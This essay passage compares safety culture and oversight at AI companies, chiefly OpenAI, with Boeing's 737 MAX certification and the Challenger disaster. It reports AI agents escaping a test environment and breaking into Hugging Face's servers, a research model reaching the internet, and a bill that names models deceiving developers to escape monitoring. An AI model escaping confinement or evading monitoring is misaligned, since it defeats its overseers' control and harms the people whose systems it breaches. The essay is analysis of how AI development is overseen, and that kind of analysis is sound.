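*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes a more detailed case. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. A breach of safety norms comes to seem normal because no disaster has followed it, and this can happen without anyone being malicious or even careless. Engineers had seen erosion in the seals of the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, and each safe return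 made the next launch easier to approve.

The paper identifies four mechanisms behind this process in the Challenger disaster, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 737 MAX crashes, and argues that all four are at work in AI companies:

- Production pressure shifts the burden of proof. Engineers who wanted to delay Challenger had to show that the launch was unsafe, where NASA had once required proof that it was safe. The paper argues that competition now puts the same burden on anyone who wants to delay an AI model.
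- False assurance comes from past success. A company may treat a model's uneventful release as proof that its safety tests work.
- Structural secrecy means that the ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it. Operators at Three Mile Island dealt with routine faults through informal workarounds that nobody analysed. At an AI company, a safety team's concerns may not reach those who decide on a launch.
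- Erosion of independent oversight occurs when a regulator comes to trust a company instead of checking it. The paper's example is delegated certification at Boeing, which it compares to AI companies' testing of their own models.

The MAX fits some of these much better than others. The Southwest contract shows production pressure, and key certification engineers did not know about the change to MCAS, which is a good example of structural secrecy. But MCAS was new, and the first crash came nineteen months after the FAA certified the aircraft, so there was no long run of visible breaches that people gradually learned to accept, as there had been with the shuttle's seals.

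The Center for AI Policy and Barkett and colleagues both base their arguments on the MAX crashes rather than the door-plug blowout, although the blowout is closer to what Vaughan described. Boeing's workers repeatedly broke the rule about recording removals, and production continued. It is unknown whether the workers had come to see these breaches as normal.

The choice of cases also limits the argument. Barkett and colleagues picked three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that such cases can't show how often the same mechanisms end in failure. Many organisations work under commercial pressure for decades without a catastrophe. To estimate the risk to AI companies, researchers would have to study those organisations too.

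### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

Most of the public evidence about safety culture at AI companies comes from people who left OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, resigned in May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike added that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power for its research. The complaint about computing power is more useful because it could be checked against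 OpenAI's records.

Kokotajlo estimated that about half of OpenAI's staff working on AGI safety had left by August. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on employees who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. He could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving, but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it.

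Miles Brundage, who led a team working on policy for advanced AI, left OpenAI in October (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier AI company was ready for AGI, and gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Because his warning was about the whole industry, it is weak evidence that OpenAI in particular had got worse.

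### Warnings and dismissals in 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by three supporters of AI whistleblowers, says OpenAI had already caught the agents breaking their confinement but failed to monitor their reasoning. It also says that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in response to criticism of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

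The OpenAI case somewhat resembles Boeing's simulator test of MCAS, since both companies had evidence of a hazard before the harm occurred. But Boeing's result came to light only after two crashes, while OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report within about two months.

Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It first said they had broken its procedures for handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later it cited a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details of what the researchers had done (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

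The researchers deny dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak had been a point of contact for METR, and said he was told the reason was how he communicated with it. Balesni had worked on a commitment between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and had reported it within minutes.

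Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing what the three shared and what permission they had. If OpenAI's account is right, the company enforced an ordinary rule about confidential information. Even so, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking frankly to outside evaluators, which the researchers wrote that they feared. The expert panel's advice to Boeing applies here too. An investigation must be independent enough of management for employees to trust that it is not retaliation.

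On 3 October David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic. He called the company's culture "broken". He argued that OpenAI's method of releasing a product, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. The quotations appear in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

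Robinson wants AI companies to copy the layers of backup found in nuclear plants and busy airports, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Boeing's critics usually say the company departed from a more careful past, whereas Robinson describes trial and error as the way OpenAI has always succeeded.

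OpenAI has also changed its reporting lines. WIRED reported that Mia Glaese had taken over leadership across research and safety, and that Johannes Heidecke had stepped down as head of safety systems. The company said safety staff should take part earlier and more directly in decisions about models and launches. This might give them more influence, but Barkett and colleagues recommend the opposite arrangement, in which safety staff report to managers who are not responsible for meeting launch dates.

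Other AI companies besides OpenAI have also lost such people. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned of a high risk of human extinction from AI. Barkett and colleagues also cite a February 2026 report by the news site Tech Brew on employees who left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI amid safety concerns. A prediction like Coxon's is mainly about the technology, and someone could make it even at a company with an excellent safety culture.

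### How much the departures prove

The panel at Boeing heard from people who had stayed as well as from critics. Accounts of OpenAI come largely from people who resigned or lost their jobs, who are more likely to think badly of the company than colleagues who stayed. But some former employees may have kept quiet, because in 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth rather than sign, which is good evidence that he was sincere.

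The estimate that half the AGI safety staff left also needs a baseline. It would mean much less if other researchers were leaving as quickly, or if OpenAI was hiring new safety staff to replace them. Robinson wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", which suggests that people don't stay at OpenAI for long or that most of them were hired recently.

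Some of those who left went on to build AI elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor as head of safety systems, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with other OpenAI researchers. A researcher may move to a rival because they expect it to be safer, which would reflect badly on OpenAI but not on the whole industry, or because it offers a better job. AI researchers can change employers much more easily than airliner engineers, so a resignation alone is weaker evidence of how serious their concerns are.

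Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive evidence of normalization of deviance. The departures are consistent with it but, in their view, also with "organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They propose to distinguish the two by when AI companies revise their safety policies. They would expect a company that is learning to change its policies in response to new safety information, and one whose standards are slipping to relax them when competitors move ahead.

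### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI's decisions to stop work in 2026 are the best evidence against the claim that it simply puts products first. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described that pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) and said its most advanced training now runs without live internet access. It also held back a new model over safety concerns. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) describes a delay, while The News International reports that OpenAI cancelled the model.

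Boeing kept delivering the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash and stopped only when regulators grounded the aircraft after the second crash. OpenAI, by contrast, halted work in September over an incident far less serious than a fatal crash. This looks like learning by Barkett and colleagues' test, because the company responded to new safety information. Its release of GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI itself described as harder to monitor, looks less like learning. Koch points out that the release came two days after the company's chief scientist said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

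Robinson accused OpenAI of relying on failures to find out what needed fixing, not of ignoring them. The pauses do little to answer that criticism, and the September pause began only after a model had reached the internet.

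## Companies that check their own products

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause its training in 2026 and when to resume. The FAA gave Boeing some of the same freedom by letting Boeing's own employees do most of the certification work on the 737 MAX. But those employees applied standards that the FAA had written, whereas an AI company writes most of its own.

### How Boeing certifies for the FAA

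Before a new airliner can carry passengers, its maker must show that the design meets FAA standards, and the FAA must find that it does. US law lets the FAA delegate much of its checking to qualified people outside government, and the agency has done so for more than fifty years. Aviation authorities in other countries do the same. The FAA delegates because a manufacturer's engineers know their product better than any official, and because it has too few staff to check every part of a modern airliner.

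Until 2005 the FAA individually appointed the representatives who checked aircraft on its behalf. Some worked for manufacturers, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. That year the FAA created a programme under which it authorises a company, and an experienced company then chooses the representatives. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describe how this worked at Boeing. The company appointed, paid and supervised about 1,500 representatives, who inspected and tested parts of aircraft and decided whether they complied with the rules. The FAA was supposed to delegate well-understood or low-risk work, keep new or safety-critical designs for its own engineers, and review the representatives' work before it approved the aircraft.

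The division of work between the FAA and Boeing changed during the MAX's certification. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The agency at first kept responsibility for safety documents on MCAS but later handed them to Boeing. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior.

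Boeing's managers controlled the representatives' careers, so they could put pressure on them. The company also placed managers and advisers between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly so that fewer questions would reach the agency. An international review commissioned by the FAA found that this made it harder for people to communicate concerns freely. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that representatives used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

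The House committee's staff found several occasions when representatives knew something important that the FAA did not. In 2013 one of them approved a plan to describe MCAS outside Boeing as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". In 2016 another asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues concluded that it broke no requirement, and nobody told the FAA. In 2017 a third knew that a warning meant to show when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft, and did not report it either.

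No rule specifically required representatives to pass on such concerns, so they might have said nothing even if no one had pressured them. Their silence is therefore weak evidence of intimidation, but much better evidence that the FAA relied on people who had no duty to tell it what they knew.

### What the figures measure

The House committee's staff cite a finding by the Transportation Department's inspector general that four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. Critics often say that Boeing certified 96 percent of its own work, but the inspector general's similar figure covers all four companies together. It also counts a routine check as much as a review of flight-control software. For the MAX, the FAA had delegated 87 percent of tasks by late 2016. The FAA's decision to delegate documents on MCAS is more damaging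 than any of these percentages, because the system was new and could overpower the pilots' other controls.

The figures on pressure come from a November 2016 Boeing survey, which a whistleblower gave to the committee. More than 520 representatives took part, about a third of the total. Of those who answered, 39 percent perceived "potential undue pressure", and four-fifths of that group had encountered it more than once. The committee's staff sometimes write that these people had experienced undue pressure, which is a stronger claim. The survey also found that 29 percent worried about consequences if they reported such pressure. This figure does not measure how many were afraid to report a defect in an aircraft.

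Even on the narrower reading, these numbers are high for people whose job was to judge their employer's work. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97 percent of those surveyed understood how to report pressure, which did not answer the question. The later surveys of interference measured something different, so they can't show that pressure fell from 39 percent.

Pressure also reached the FAA. In a survey of the agency's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. But the committee's staff found cases in which senior FAA managers had overruled their own experts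 in Boeing's favour, including one about the MAX's rudder cables.

Delegation did not make flying more dangerous overall. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, the years after the new programme came fully into use. The count excludes both MAX crashes because foreign airlines operated those aircraft. The committee's staff argue that this safety record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

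### The 2020 reform law

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 kept delegated certification but changed who controls it. The FAA must approve each new representative a manufacturer selects. The law forbids managers from interfering with representatives' work and protects the representatives' right to speak directly to FAA staff. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs, including systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate work on a critical design feature until it has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

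These provisions closely match what went wrong with MCAS. They do less about money, since Boeing still employs the representatives and sets their pay.

### Safety frameworks and voluntary promises

A frontier AI company's safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities it will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the protections needed for a model that has them. The company runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model, and it can also rewrite the framework.

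In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models advanced faster than its ability to meet its own safety requirements. It dropped that promise in February 2026. It now commits itself to publishing safety plans and regular risk reports, and would consider a delay only in narrower circumstances. It argued that if careful companies stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. By Barkett and colleagues' test, relaxing a rule for that reason is a sign of slipping standards. However, Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons, whereas the drift that Vaughan described at NASA was gradual and unnoticed. Anthropic was also able to repeal its own rule, while Boeing could influence how the FAA applied a standard but could not repeal one.

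Outsiders do test some AI models. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that let the US government test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In August the government and the main AI companies met at the White House to settle how such reviews would work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the details were not public. Airlines and passengers, by contrast, can read the standards that Boeing has to meet.

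OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" in the accord's title simply means AI. The companies promised internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

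The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some in December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, a company may hire someone to check its controls before it has decided what those controls must achieve.

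### The rules that bind AI companies

Some laws do apply to AI companies. *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper by the physicist and former US energy official Steven Koonin (2026), lists the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California and New York that impose transparency and safety obligations on developers of frontier models. California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The EU began enforcing its rules for providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the consultancy Enterprise DNA (2026).

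None of these laws requires a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for sharing models with government evaluators. Koonin points out that, by its own terms, the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing.

The main difference between the two cases is that aviation already had binding rules and independent investigations, while reformers are asking AI companies to accept such a system for the first time. The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft, and it grounded the MAX after the second crash. The NTSB did not need Boeing's invitation to investigate the door plug. Congress obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Critics accuse Boeing of weakening this system, whereas AI companies had no strict regulator to weaken. Boeing's history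 is still a warning for the design of AI oversight, because even an agency with the power to ground aircraft came to depend on the company it was overseeing.

### Proposals for outside auditors

Some AI executives have asked for compulsory checks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that lawmakers should treat powerful AI models somewhat like cars or aeroplanes and require new models to pass safety tests before release. Outside organisations and government experts would carry out some of the tests.

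*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more detailed plan. Its first author, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI in 2024. The main proposal is that auditors get secure access to confidential information, including a model's internal workings, records of how the company made decisions, and interviews with staff. According to the paper, most outside assessments now rely on public information. When a company does give an assessor more, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, the scope and what the assessor publishes.

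The plan has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they get more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the most advanced developers adopt the second level soon, and say the top two are not yet feasible. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would probably gain work from the plan, but they openly acknowledge how little an audit can guarantee today.

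Boeing's history supports examining the whole company, not just its products. The FAA reviewed parts of the MAX, but the important facts about MCAS were in emails, meetings and simulator results that it did not see. An auditor who tested only a finished AI model would also miss this kind of evidence.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed private verifiers, who would audit how the developers handle risk and report to federal overseers. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes theft of a model, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk (U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)). Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme that lets the state approve up to five such verifiers. Their certificates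 would help a company in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

The main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that a strict verifier would risk losing customers to a lenient one. It proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money. That would work best for harms that are frequent enough to price and small enough for an insurer to pay. A catastrophe could cost more than the insurer's entire capital, and the insurer would lose little from any damage beyond that amount.

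A hired verifier would still be more independent than a Boeing representative, who was an employee. Boeing's case also suggests that who chooses the checker matters, separately from who pays. Before 2005, manufacturers also paid many of the representatives, but the FAA appointed them. Congress partly restored that arrangement in 2020. A similar rule for AI would let a public body assign verifiers to companies while the companies paid them. Brundage and colleagues suggest other safeguards: standard contracts that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

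### Can outsiders check AI development?

The FAA delegates because the companies have the expertise, and that argument is at least as strong for AI. Few people outside the frontier AI companies have trained models as large as theirs, so a regulator that tried to do all the testing itself would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists. This supports using the company's knowledge, but it does not settle who should make the final judgement. The FAA's trouble with the MAX was partly that it had too few experienced engineers to question what Boeing told it.

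More fundamentally, Koonin doubts that outsiders can supervise AI companies as they do nuclear weapons programmes or banks. Inspectors can monitor nuclear weapons programmes because uranium enrichment requires large plants and rare materials. Training an AI model requires chips that anyone can buy, and he argues that from outside it looks like any other heavy computing job. Anyone can copy the finished model in seconds. He also thinks that an AI company unhappy with supervision could move abroad or release its models publicly, whereas a bank needs its charter and access to the central bank.

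Koonin's argument is mostly about controlling AI development worldwide. It has much less force against audits of the six companies that signed the accord, which are all American and publicly known. Koonin himself would require frontier companies in the US to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to open them to a government body. He warns that such duties can turn into "compliance theater", as happened at Boeing when an inspector approved the work around the door plug because the signatures were in order.

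He also doubts that a safety test before release would work, because models have too many uses and change too quickly. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy aircraft certification.

### Why airliners are reliable

The sociologist John Downer, who wrote *Rational Accidents*, questions whether certification explains the safety of airliners. To build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, engineers must foresee everything that is likely to go wrong in that time. For each tenfold improvement, they must anticipate rarer events, and their tests and models become less likely to include them all. Yet Downer points out in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the accident record implies the critical systems of modern airliners fail less than once in a billion hours. To test for even a billion hours, a manufacturer would have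 to fly a thousand aircraft day and night for more than a century.

Downer's explanation is that manufacturers learned from experience. Over decades they investigated failures and near misses, accepted findings of fault, and kept their designs stable enough for lessons from one aircraft to apply to the next, often by delaying or giving up promising innovations. Regulators could not fully enforce this because it depended on judgement. For example, they could demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but could never define a light modification perfectly. Boeing's decision to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system is a good example of this problem.

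If Downer is right, an AI regulator as strong as the FAA would not make AI models as reliable as airliners. A popular model accumulates use much faster than an aircraft does, but its developer soon changes or replaces it, and it is uncertain how much of the experience applies to the next one. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want conclusions to expire when their assumptions no longer hold, and they want automated monitoring between audits. Users would then know when an audit is out of date, but AI models would still lack the decades of service that airliners have had.

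Downer calls rigorous analysis and oversight vital, and regards missing bolts as the kind of simple mistake they should prevent. Outside checks on AI companies could also catch simple mistakes, such as failing to monitor agents that had already broken out of their confinement.

In his account, investigating failures also matters at least as much as approval before release. The NTSB publishes its accident reports whether or not the company involved wants it to, and airlines and manufacturers learn from them. By contrast, OpenAI itself brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.
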